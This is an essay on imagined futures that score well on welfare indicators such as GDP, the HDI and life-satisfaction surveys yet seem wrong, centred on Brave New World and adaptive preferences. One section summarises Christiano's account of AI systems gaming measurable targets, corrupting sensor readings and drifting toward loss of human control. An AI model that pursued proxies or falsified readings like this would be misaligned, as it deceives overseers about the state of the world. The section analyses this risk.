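# Futures that score well on standard welfare indicators yet seem deeply wrong

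## What welfare indicators measure and where a future can fool them

A welfare indicator is a number that governments and researchers compute from observable data and use to judge how well a population is doing. Gross domestic product (GDP) per person is the best known. Others combine health, schooling and income, or average people's answers when asked how their lives are going. These indicators work tolerably well for comparing existing countries. They work less well for certain imagined futures, which would score near the top even though most people who hear them described think something has gone badly wrong. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions its citizens to like their place in life and hands out a drug for bad moods. Other writers have imagined people who spend their lives in simulations they believe are real, populations with electrodes in the pleasure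 centres of their brains, and a humanity that AI systems keep safe, rich and powerless.

Philosophers use futures that score well on welfare indicators yet seem deeply wrong to test theories of what makes a life go well. These cases also bear on policy, because institutions already use welfare indicators to guide their decisions. The headline finding of the United Nations Development Programme's annual survey, *Human Development Report 2026*, was that the world's Human Development Index rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At the 2025 pace, the world would reach the index's "very high" band around 2060 instead of around 2030.

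### Six indicators

Six indicators make up a scorecard for judging a future: GDP per person, the Human Development Index, average life satisfaction, average affect balance, preference satisfaction, and an index of civil and political freedom.

Statisticians compute GDP by adding household consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. Dividing by the number of residents gives GDP per person, which must also be adjusted for price levels when comparing countries. Most goods and services are counted at their market price. If a father cooks a meal for his children, only the cost of the ingredients is added to GDP, but if they buy the same meal from a restaurant staffed by robots, the whole bill is added. GDP does not measure who received the goods and services or whether anyone benefited from them.

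The Human Development Index (HDI) adds health and education to income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the arithmetic. Each component lies between two "goalposts", a minimum that counts as 0 and a maximum that counts as 1:

- health index = (life expectancy at birth − 20) / (85 − 20)
- education index = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (mean years of schooling / 15)
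- income index = (ln GNI per person − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)
- HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

GNI, or gross national income, is similar to GDP but counts what a country's residents earn wherever they earn it. The formula uses 2021 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. Expected years are the years of schooling a child starting school can expect to receive, and mean years are the average that adults have completed. The last line is the geometric mean of the three indices, which is the cube root of their product. In 2023, Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years, 10.4 expected and 3.2 mean years of schooling, and an income of $3,806 per person. Its life expectancy, education and income indices were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550. Its HDI was therefore 0.515, which is in the "low" band, while the "very high" band begins at 0.800.

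The HDI's income index is logarithmic, so each doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.105, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. Income above $75,000 adds nothing, and nine countries, including Norway and Qatar, had already passed that ceiling in 2023. The HDI can distinguish Benin from Norway, but it gives a perfect 1 to every future with 85-year lives, long schooling and incomes above the ceiling, however rich that future is.

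Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. The most widely used question is the Cantril ladder, which the social researcher Hadley Cantril devised in the 1960s and the polling company Gallup asks in more than 150 countries. Respondents picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best life they could possibly have and the bottom is the worst. The interviewer then asks on which step "you personally feel you stand at this time". The annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer to this one question, weighted to make the sample representative. Gallup's poll typically reaches more than 100,000 people a year, according to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction*.

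Other surveys ask directly: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" In Gallup data from 2007 to 2010, this question and the ladder ranked countries in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) found a correlation just under 0.6 in the Global Flourishing Study, which put both questions to the same people in 22 countries in 2023. Egypt came near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. Changing the survey while keeping the question mattered as much: African countries averaged 1.8 points higher on satisfaction in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's poll. The same paper found that the links between people's circumstances and their answers held up better than the rankings, so the answers do carry information, but the results varied this much even though nobody was trying to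 raise them.

Affect balance measures feelings rather than judgements, by subtracting unpleasant feelings from pleasant ones over some period. According to the World Happiness Report, surveys commonly ask people whether they felt enjoyment, worry or some other emotion during a lot of the previous day, yes or no. If 60 per cent of the answers about pleasant feelings are yes and 30 per cent of those about unpleasant ones are, the balance is plus 30 points. These figures are invented, but the World Happiness Report (2026) did find positive emotions about twice as frequent as negative ones. Affect and life satisfaction can diverge. Answers on the ladder rise with income, Gallup notes, whereas daily feelings seem to be more closely related to how much time people spend with others.

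Preference satisfaction, the extent to which people get what they want, has no standard national index. Economists usually infer it from choices. If a person pays $10 for something she would have bought at $15, she has gained $5 worth of satisfied preference, and these gains can be added up across buyers. The alternative is to ask people what they want and compute the share of those wants that are met, weighted by strength. Someone with ten equally strong wants, seven of them met, scores 0.7. The score rises to 1 if he gets the other three, or if he stops wanting them. This is the problem with adaptive preferences, the philosophers' term for preferences that have shrunk to fit what a person can get.

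Unlike the other indicators, the freedom index is based on analysts' ratings. Analysts for Freedom House, an American non-profit, give each country 0 to 4 points on each of ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. They look at elections, courts, newspapers and police. They don't survey citizens about whether they feel free, so a country's score doesn't rise if its people stop minding censorship.

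### Three theories of well-being

The choice of an indicator reflects a view, often unstated, about what is good for a person. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go well or badly, and its natural indicator is affect balance. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Preference satisfaction fits these theories directly, and GDP fits them indirectly, assuming that people spend their money on what they want. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or freedom, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. The HDI and the freedom index fit these theories, since a year of schooling counts the same whether or not the pupil enjoyed it. Life satisfaction does not fit neatly into any of the three groups. It relies on the person's own judgement, as desire theories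 do, but the person is judging their life as a whole rather than counting which wants were met, and they can rate it highly while feeling miserable or being mistaken about the facts.

Each theory has serious defenders, and a future that looks like a disaster under one can be a success under another. According to hedonism, a population in permanent drugged bliss lacks nothing. Readers who recoil from that future are probably relying, knowingly or not, on one of the other two theories.

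### Where a score and a life come apart

All six indicators share a structure, which a single formula captures:

I = A(r(xᵢ) for i in N)

N is the set of people included in the indicator. For each person i in N, xᵢ is the part of their state that the indicator covers. The function r is the reading someone takes of that state, such as a price, a step on a ladder scale, or a score assigned by an analyst. A is the rule that combines the readings into one number.

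| Indicator | N | x | r | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | residents | goods and services produced | market price | sum, divided by population |
| HDI | residents | length of life, schooling, income | years and log dollars, placed between goalposts | average within each dimension, then geometric mean |
| Life satisfaction | survey respondents | how the person's life is going | a step from 0 to 10 | weighted average |
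| Affect balance | survey respondents | the previous day's feelings | yes or no | pleasant share minus unpleasant share |
| Preference satisfaction | people whose wants someone has recorded | wants, and whether the world meets them | choices or statements | weighted share, averaged over people |
| Freedom index | people living under a government | rights they can use in practice | analysts' points | sum |

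The formula fits some indicators only loosely. GDP measures the monetary value of an economy's output without tracing it to particular people, and the freedom analysts score a country's institutions rather than assessing each citizen. The formula is still useful because it shows where a score can rise while welfare does not.

A future can get a misleadingly high score by changing N, the population counted, either by adding members with high scores (perhaps digital minds) or by losing members with low ones. It can also raise r, the reading, without the state that normally produces it, as when a drug moves people up the ladder but improves nothing else in their lives. It can raise the result of A, the combining rule, by concentrating gains where the rule gives them the most weight, so that a large contented majority hides a small group in misery. Finally, something missing from x, such as the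 truth of people's beliefs, can collapse without lowering the score.

Existing statistics already show milder versions of these problems. Suppose ninety people stand on step 9 of the ladder and ten on step 0. Their average is 8.1, higher than that of a hundred people who all stand on step 8. The averaging rule matters as much for the HDI. Nepal's was 0.622 in 2023, but it fell nearly 30 per cent, to 0.437, when UNDP discounted each component for how unequally Nepalis share it. The HDI also omits people's relationship with nature, which the 2026 report measures with a new Nature Relationship Index covering 152 countries and territories. UNDP reports that countries with low HDIs average 0.62 on this index and those with very high HDIs average 0.61. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a country's relationship with nature from its HDI band.

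Some of these faults are harder to detect and correct than others. Anyone who has the individual answers can recompute a misleading average, and a better survey can include a missing variable once somebody thinks of it. A corrupted reading is worse because the raw data are wrong, so no recalculation can recover the truth. More data may not help at all with N, the number of individuals counted, because whether to include an animal or a computer program is partly a moral question that someone has to answer before the counting starts.

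### What a counterexample can prove

Suppose a future scores 9.5 on the ladder but is bad for the people in it. What that proves depends on what the indicator's defender had claimed.

The defender may have defined being well off as rating one's life highly. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so a single case in which rating and welfare diverge refutes it. The case need not be likely or even technically feasible, which is why philosophers can use examples involving electrodes and imaginary machines.

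Or the defender may have offered a proxy, something easy to observe that usually accompanies welfare in real conditions. A proxy can remain useful despite exotic counterexamples. Doctors, for example, use a child's height as evidence of nutrition. Growth hormone can make a child taller without more food, so a sensible doctor doesn't rely on height for children taking the hormone, but still uses it for others. Most official indicators are meant only as proxies. UNDP calls each dimension of the HDI a proxy for capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. When China crossed the 0.800 threshold for "very high" human development in the 2026 report, People's Daily (2026), in *中国人类发展指数升至0.813，意味着什么* ("China's HDI has risen to 0.813: what does it mean?"), celebrated at length but cautioned that "very high" is a grouping term, not an absolute judgement on each individual's standard of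 living.

Three claims conflict: the indicator tracks welfare in this future, the future scores high, and the future is bad for those who live in it. The high score is part of the description, which leaves three possible responses. One can reject the indicator entirely. One can restrict its range, and say that the ladder is a fair guide to Denmark and Zimbabwe but not to a society where the state manages people's moods. Or one can accept that the future is good and attribute the sense of wrongness to unfamiliarity or prejudice. Committed hedonists often choose this last response, which deserves more respect than it usually gets, since many arrangements that once struck most people as unnatural turned out to be fine.

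A future may be unjust, or waste humanity's chances, without being bad for any of its inhabitants. If such a future scores well on a welfare indicator, the score is still correct, because the indicator is meant to measure only welfare. The objection is to treating welfare as the only thing that counts.

### Why AI raises the stakes

Restricting the range works only while the world stays inside it, and optimisation tends to push the world out. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general pattern, in which optimising for a metric can improve a system at first but becomes useless or harmful when people push it too far. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A ministry ordered to raise the average ladder score, for example, could choose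 policies that improve lives or policies that only change people's survey answers. With a small budget and a short list of ideas, it will mostly find familiar policies that improve lives. A system that can search millions of policies will also find many that only change the answers, and it will pick those if they score higher. The indicator's good record under the ministry is then poor evidence that it is still reliable, because nobody could search so widely at the time.

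Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) put this worry about AI in a form that became standard. It contrasts easy-to-measure goals with the harder goals they stand for. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime. One can also improve a person's reported life satisfaction without actually helping them "live a good life".

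Christiano argued that machine learning works by trial and error, which is powerful wherever results show up quickly as numbers. An election campaign can test a hundred messages on a voter and keep the ones that win the vote. It cannot test in the same way whether that vote will help create the society the voter wants, because that result can't be measured quickly. People have always found measurable goals easier to pursue, but machine learning widens the gap by trying vastly more strategies. As it does, the measures stop tracking the goals they stood for. Police forces that aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security end up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. For a while people notice and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that work over to trial and error as well, with its own measurable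 target.

The 2019 post called the outcome "going out with a whimper", and much of it would score well on welfare indicators. People really would get richer for a time. Looking prosperous would itself be one of the easy targets, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. In an earlier text, which the researcher Carl Shulman quoted in the discussion under the post, Christiano explains that producing false readings is often easier than improving the world (changing r rather than x, in the notation above), because far fewer constraints govern what reaches a sensor than govern what the world is like.

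Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. In the discussion, he wrote that in his median outcome people get AI systems to do what they intend well enough to avoid catastrophe. Where people fail, he expected that they would most often still avoid the crudest failures, such as systems that kill people or tamper with sensors, at least for a long time. He argued that most routes to a corrupted sensor pass through stages with hints of corruption that a weaker AI could recognise. He thought this protection would eventually break down, but only at a late stage.

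*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people would probably not let it go that far. They try a new method everywhere, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there; computers, for instance, did not make anyone forget about love or justice. The reply gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way of finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later had a computer use it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly.

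Commenters on the critique answered that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas the systems in question would act on their own and might do a lot before anyone noticed. The vinegar was also an obvious mistake, while a rising life satisfaction score looks like success.

Shulman's own doubt is harder to answer. Commenting on Christiano's post, he argued that half-successful AI is unstable. If people have systems that are fairly well aligned with what they want, they will immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and undo the manipulation. If they have lost the power to undo it, they will go on to lose almost all control. Either way, there would be no long, comfortable decline during which the statistics stay excellent. Another commenter replied that a roughly aligned system may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to fix alignment, so the rescue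 works only if they can check its proposals. Christiano partly conceded the point about timing, saying that the period he had described might seem brief to an onlooker, perhaps on the order of a year before outright takeover.

After that exchange, Shulman still has a good case that a world with misleadingly good indicators may not stay that way for long. But the indicators might not give any warning in the meantime. They could be excellent in the year before a loss of control, when it would be a mistake to trust them.

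People who accept Christiano's argument also disagree about what kind of future it describes. One commenter on the critique imagined a world where everyone alive leads a great life, with love, honour and justice, but has little say over the future. The commenter had discussed this with about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared the picture. They expected life to be worse from moment to moment than it is now. High life satisfaction scores would be accurate in the commenter's world, because the loss there is people's say over the future, which the ladder was never meant to record. The same scores would be false if the others are right.

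## Contentment made by conditioning and drugs in Brave New World

In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagined a World State where ten unelected Controllers govern two billion people and there is very little discontent. The story is set 632 years after Henry Ford's first Model T, from which citizens count their years. The novel is unusually well suited to testing welfare indicators because Huxley explains in detail how the state makes people happy.

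### How the World State does it

Conditioning begins before birth. Technicians fertilise eggs in test tubes and grow the embryos in bottles, which travel along a conveyor for 267 days. The five castes, from highest to lowest, are Alphas, Betas, Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons. Alphas do the demanding jobs and Epsilons the simplest labour. Each Alpha or Beta comes from its own egg, but for the lower castes technicians make one egg bud into as many as 96 identical embryos. They also reduce the embryos' oxygen, giving less to each lower caste. To give future tropical workers a horror of cold, they send the embryos through hot and cool tunnels and X-ray them in the cool ones. The director of the London hatchery tells his students that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny".

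Conditioning continues in the nursery. Nurses put picture books and roses in front of eight-month-old Deltas, wait until the babies reach them, then set off sirens and an electric shock. After 200 repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The state fears that reading might undo their conditioning. It objects to flowers because earlier lower-caste generations, who learned to love the countryside, paid for transport to get there but bought nothing else. The state now teaches the lower castes to hate the countryside but love country sports that need elaborate equipment.

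Older children learn in their sleep, from voices under their pillows. Early experimenters tried to teach facts this way and failed. One boy could recite a sentence naming the Nile as Africa's longest river, but could not say which river was the longest. The method works for attitudes because they don't require such understanding. Beta children hear 120 times a night, three nights a week for thirty months, that Alphas work too hard, that Gammas are stupid and that they are glad to be Betas. Another lesson teaches an answer to the question a welfare survey would ask. Lenina Crowne, who works in the hatchery, and her lover Henry Foster assure each other that everybody's happy now, words they heard 150 times a night for twelve years.

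Adults take soma, a drug that lifts mood, causes pleasant hallucinations and leaves no hangover. Factory workers collect four half-gram tablets after each day's work and six on Saturdays. When a crowd of Deltas riots because a visitor has thrown their ration out of a window, the police spray soma vapour and play a soothing speech until the rioters hug one another.

A few people still do not fit in. Bernard Marx, a psychologist, is too short for an Alpha and resents it. Helmholtz Watson writes slogans for the state and feels that he has something more important to say, but doesn't know what. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, sends such people to islands and tells them they will meet the most interesting men and women in the world there.

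Exiling dissidents directly raises the average score only slightly. If one person in a hundred stood on step 2 of the ladder and everyone else on 9.5, the mean would still be above 9.4. But a dissident shows his neighbours another way to live, and they might start to want it. Mond bans Shakespeare's *Othello* partly for this reason. He also suppresses a brilliant biology paper because it might lead the higher castes to think that life has some purpose beyond well-being.

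### The scorecard

Huxley gives few statistics, so most of these scores are estimates.

| Indicator | Likely score | Grounds in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | high | citizens learn to discard things and buy new ones |
| HDI | 0.85 at best, possibly far lower | people die at about sixty; schooling depends on caste |
| Life satisfaction | close to 10 | people cannot picture a better life and have learned to call themselves happy |
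| Affect balance | strongly positive | light work, constant amusement and soma |
| Preference satisfaction | close to 1 | people want only what they can get |
| Freedom index | close to 0 | unelected rulers, banned books, exile at a Controller's word |

Deliberate policy accounts for much of the GDP entry. The state once forced everyone to consume a fixed amount each year, and people resisted. Sleep lessons now make them want new clothes and despise mending, and the Controllers approve a new game only if it needs at least as much equipment as the most complicated existing one. These purchases raise GDP, whatever created the demand. Yet Mond gives up some production to keep people content. He shelves thousands of labour-saving plans and keeps a third of the population farming, although factories could synthesise all the food. When an earlier government gave Ireland a four-hour working day,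 the extra leisure brought unrest and a large rise in soma use.

Affect balance would fall slightly because of a compulsory monthly treatment, the Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenaline to imitate rage and fear. In a survey about the previous day, about one respondent in thirty would have had the treatment that day. Preference satisfaction would hardly fall at all. Mond boasts that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". When he asks some students whether they have ever had to wait long for something they wanted, one recalls with horror that he waited nearly four weeks for a girl to sleep with him.

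By contrast, the World State scores low on the freedom index. Lenina insists that she is free, "free to have the most wonderful time", but her opinion is not part of the score.

The HDI needs some arithmetic. The length of life comes from one remark of Bernard's, that people stay almost fully youthful until sixty and then die. If that is the life expectancy, and education and income get full marks:

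- health index = (60 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.615
- HDI = (0.615 × 1 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.85

This score is in the "very high" band, although life expectancy is slightly below Benin's. The geometric mean penalizes early death, but not enough to outweigh perfect marks on everything else.

Those perfect marks are generous. The novel gives no average income, and its education is hard to score. Every child grows up in a state institution, and some sleep lessons continue until seventeen. If statisticians counted all of this as schooling, the education index would be close to 1, since the formula uses years of attendance and not what pupils learn. If they counted only ordinary classes, it would be much lower. The Deltas' newspaper contains only words of one syllable, and Beta children learn that Epsilons cannot read at all. Any education index under about 0.83 would take the World State out of the "very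 high" band. An index of 0.5 would give an HDI of (0.615 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.67, in the "medium" band. Mond compares the population to an iceberg, with one-ninth above the waterline. If only that ninth went to school, making the education index 0.11, the HDI would be 0.41, below Benin's.

The novel is a clearer counterexample to satisfaction measures than to the HDI. On almost any reading of the text, its society scores high on life satisfaction, affect balance and preference satisfaction, but it scores high on the HDI only if one counts conditioning as schooling and overlooks the citizens' early deaths.

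### Raising a score by lowering the standard

Someone who rates her life compares it with a standard, and on the Cantril ladder the standard is explicit. A simple model of her answer is:

R = 10 × (q − w) / (b − w)

Here q is how good her life is, and w and b are the worst and best lives she can picture for herself. Suppose q is 40, w is 0 and b is 100, which puts her on step 4. A government could bring her to step 9.5 by improving her life until q reached 95, or by leaving her life alone and narrowing her imagination until b fell to about 42. The survey result would be the same. Real respondents don't do this calculation, but their answers also depend on what they compare their lives with.

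Most of the World State's conditioning lowers b. A Delta who recoils from books and has never been alone cannot miss reading or solitude. The state also lowers w, as when Mond describes the old family home to students as filthy, diseased and suffocating, so vividly that one boy is nearly sick. If such lessons moved w from 0 to −100 while q stayed at 40 and b at 100, the rating would rise from 4 to 7.

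Mond gives an example of what happens when standards stay high. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, equipped them and left them to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the menial jobs. Within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them, and the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond also says that the lower castes are happier than the higher ones. If he is right, a planner who wanted the highest average happiness would produce as few Alphas as the economy could manage with. Huxley invented the experiment, so it is not evidence about real people, but it shows how pursuing the highest average would shape the population.

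### Sour grapes, widows and brick carriers

Lowered standards are also a problem in ordinary life, where they take the form of adaptive preferences. Three influential accounts differ over what makes a preference suspect.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's new taste is an adaptive preference, which frustration produces through a process he neither chooses nor notices. Elster contrasted this process with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options change, as when the fox wants the grapes again once he can reach them.

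Bernard fits Elster's account of sour grapes well. He sneers at the casual sex and noisy parties around him while envying Helmholtz's success with women. Then he brings home John, the Savage, who grew up outside the World State on a reservation in New Mexico. Everyone wants to meet John, women start accepting Bernard, and his quarrel with society fades. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, traces Bernard's rebelliousness entirely to a sense of caste inferiority, and notes that Huxley made him less admirable as he revised the manuscript. The Deltas, unlike the fox who wanted the grapes, never wanted what they can't have. Elster treated manipulation as a separate phenomenon, so his account explains Bernard better than it explains the contented majority.

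The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have been poor or powerless for so long that they no longer complain. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were generally worse off in that society. Sen concluded that people's own assessments can hide deprivation, and that researchers should look at what people are able to do and be. His work on these capabilities helped inspire the HDI. This helps explain why the HDI is a better measure of life in the World State than the ladder is, since deaths at sixty lower the index even if people don't mind dying then.

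Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, judges preferences mainly by their content. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years. Men there earned more and could move up to better jobs, but she could not, and she regarded this as simply the way things were. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, including health, the use of imagination and thought, and the ability to plan one's own life. She argues that people can fall below a decent minimum even if they accept their situation. The Deltas' contentment counts for very little by this test. However, someone has to draw up the list, and applying it will sometimes mean overruling what people sincerely say about their own lives.

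### Is a satisfied life a good one by definition?

A defender of the ladder could reply that if being well off just means judging that one's life is going well, a Delta who gives her life a 10 has a perfect life, however she came to her standard. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) calls this the life satisfaction theory. Philosophers rarely discuss it, but many social scientists are drawn to it, and the British Treasury uses life satisfaction as its main measure of how policies affect well-being.

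The theory is appealing because it makes each person the authority on her own life. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, another version of the paper, gives the example of a struggling artist, poor and miserable, who is sure his life is better than it would be if he became an accountant. It seems presumptuous to tell him he is wrong because accountants are happier.

Plant argues that this is really a desire theory. He starts from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined injecting someone with a drug that creates a strong craving for another dose every morning. The drug brings no pleasure, the supply is ample, and the person satisfies the craving each day before it becomes painful. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, the addiction is a benefit, because it creates a strong desire that the person satisfies daily. Few people would accept that. Parfit's alternative,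 the global desire theory, counts only desires about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. Most people do not want a life of addiction, so on this theory the injections make them worse off.

Plant then asks how anyone could judge their life as a whole except by forming a view of how they want it to go and comparing that with how it is going. If the judgement works this way, life satisfaction and the satisfaction of global desires are nearly the same. The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes them because satisfying a desire requires actually getting what you want, whereas life satisfaction requires only thinking that you are getting it. Plant answers that some desire theories also require only the belief, while the best-known life satisfaction theory requires more than belief. He does not claim to have ruled out every possible difference.

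If Plant is right, Parfit's remedy for the addiction case does not work in the World State. Its citizens approve of soma when they think about their lives as a whole, because they have learned slogans in its favour since childhood. A planner can satisfy the theory that counts every desire by controlling people's cravings, and can satisfy the global theory as well by controlling their idea of a good life.

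Plant makes two objections of his own. One is that the theory makes well-being whimsical. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and concluded that your life could not be better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, and conclude that your life could not be worse. The theory implies that you went from the best life to the worst overnight, though nothing else changed. People rarely behave like this, but a definition of well-being has to hold in rare cases too.

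Plant rejects the defence that a person's standard for judging their life is authoritative if it is sincere. Plant gives the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who cannot shake the belief that homosexuality is wrong, though he would like to. If sincerity were enough, that belief would be authoritative and his life would be going badly. Lenina also has a sincere standard that others instilled in her as a child, but her life goes well by that standard. Plant concludes that a judgement about one's life should reflect how it is going and cannot by itself make it go well, just as believing that you are tall does not make you taller.

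Plant's other objection is that the theory leaves out too many beings. A dog that somebody sets on fire does not judge that its life is going worse, because it cannot assess its life as a whole, and neither can infants or some people with cognitive disabilities. The theory implies that nothing is good or bad for any of them, which Plant finds absurd. In Brave New World, an Epsilon lift operator reaches the top of a building, sees the afternoon sun and repeats the word "roof" in rapture until a loudspeaker orders him back down. He may be unable to rate his life on a ladder scale, but those few seconds in the sun are surely good for him.

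These objections rule out life satisfaction as a definition of well-being but not as a proxy for it, and Plant recommends that researchers keep using the surveys while they look for something better. He is sympathetic to hedonism, which avoids both problems but provides no objection to soma. Some hedonists, such as the philosopher David Pearce, openly favour engineering happiness.

### Sumner's repair

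The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to preserve people's authority to judge their own lives while excluding cases like the World State. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that a person's satisfaction counts toward their welfare only if it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if it would last once the person knew the relevant facts, so someone who is content only because he does not know that his partner is unfaithful is not doing well. It is autonomous if it is the person's own and not the result of manipulation.

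The information condition makes surprisingly little difference in the novel, because the upper castes already know most of the facts. As a child, Lenina once woke in the night and heard the voice that was teaching her. It frightened her before its repetitions soothed her back to sleep, and she still believes what it told her. Henry cheerfully explains that an Epsilon's conditioning makes him thankful not to be an Alpha. Neither draws any conclusion from this about their own opinions. When John tells a crowd of Deltas that soma is poison and that he has come to free them, they attack him.

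Sumner must therefore rely almost entirely on autonomy to discount the citizens' ratings of their lives, which exposes him to Mond's best argument. Mond says that people believe things because someone has conditioned them to, and that everyone goes through life inside a bottle of some kind. This is also true of John, whose ideas come from Shakespeare and the religion of the village where he grew up. No adult chose the standards by which she first judged her life. If all outside influence disqualified a rating, no rating would count, so Sumner has to specify which influences do.

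One candidate is the purpose of the shaping. The state makes Deltas hate flowers because flower lovers buy too little, not for the Deltas' sake. Huxley seems to have drawn the line near here. Farrell shows that in essays from the same period, Huxley accepted eugenics and rule by an elite, and thought that dictatorship and propaganda might be needed to save civilisation from collapse. He feared that such powers would serve manufacturers, who need as many customers as possible with as few different tastes as possible, and hoped for humanist rulers who would use them to improve people. But a test of purpose would permit any manipulation with a kind motive, and Mond claims to have one. He says that he withholds leisure for the workers' own good, and he gave up the science he loved to serve other people's happiness.

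An objection to the method of conditioning looks more promising, though it would also apply to much of an ordinary upbringing. Electric shocks and sleep lessons bypass reason, and the hatchery's director says that moral education should never be rational. But parents also bypass reason when they teach small children to share, long before they can follow an argument for it.

The best version of Sumner's test seems to be one that requires people to be able to examine what they learned and reject it later. A child from a strict religious home may meet other people, read other books and leave the faith. The World State prevents this by banning old books, teaching people to hate solitude and starving lower-caste embryos of oxygen. This version of the test distinguishes the World State from ordinary families without assuming that anyone chooses their standards free of outside influence.

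It still has the uncomfortable consequence of discounting the satisfaction of real people whose intellectual disabilities prevent them from revising their standards in this way, and it would be wrong to treat their satisfaction as worthless. One can answer that the Epsilon's egg could have become an Alpha, and that technicians deliberately prevented this. That is a strong complaint against the state, but it depends on the value of the abilities the Epsilon lost, which is an objective standard of the kind Sumner wanted to do without.

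### When people rate their lives higher than outsiders expect

Outsiders can do harm when they apply the idea of adaptive preference to any contentment that surprises them. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (Gerhart et al., 1994) asked American emergency staff to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of people who had such an injury were. In *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999), 54 per cent of interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 whose answers they analysed, 47 described themselves as happy. Only about half of those contacted replied, so the true share may be lower.

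Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in large German and British surveys and found that life satisfaction fell when a disability began and did not, on average, recover fully. Outsiders may therefore be right that becoming disabled often lowers life satisfaction for good, while greatly overestimating how many disabled people are unhappy.

Elizabeth Barnes, an American philosopher, warns against explaining away the high ratings disabled people give their lives. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and later in *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that such explanations usually assume what they are supposed to prove. An observer starts from the belief that disability makes life worse, hears a disabled person say her life is good, and concludes that she must have lowered her standards. On this reasoning, no testimony could count against the original belief. It would also have allowed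 people in the past to dismiss gay men and women who said they were glad to be gay. Barnes does not deny that adaptive preferences exist, but she asks for evidence of a distortion beyond the observer's surprise at the answer.

Huxley gives plenty of that evidence for the World State. He describes the electric shocks, the repetitions and the banned books directly, so nobody has to infer them from the citizens' happiness. Lenina's claim that everybody is happy also follows social pressure, because she has heard it since childhood, whereas many disabled people say their lives aren't miserable despite often hearing that they must be.

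A ratio puts the difference more exactly:

P(high rating | the life is going well) / P(high rating | the life is going badly)

The further this ratio is above 1, the more a high rating supports the conclusion that the life is going well. Lucas's finding suggests that disabled people's ratings respond to their circumstances, which keeps the ratio above 1. Conditioning pushes it towards 1, because citizens would call themselves happy whether or not their lives were going well. Lenina's answer is therefore weak evidence that her life is going well, though it is not evidence that her life is going badly. She is still right about how she feels when she takes soma and says that she feels wonderful.

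## Mass wireheading, or pleasure delivered straight to the brain

In this scenario, everyone lies in bed with an electrode in the brain's reward circuits. A weak current, or a drug with the same effect, keeps them in constant pleasure. Machines feed them, turn them to prevent bedsores and treat their illnesses. Children get their electrodes in infancy. These people have nothing except the pleasure, whereas the citizens of the World State in *Brave New World* take soma after a day's work and still have games, friends and lovers.

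The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's story *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), a man starves to death while a current runs into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven drew on real experiments, which had begun with rats about fifteen years earlier.

### What rats will do for a current

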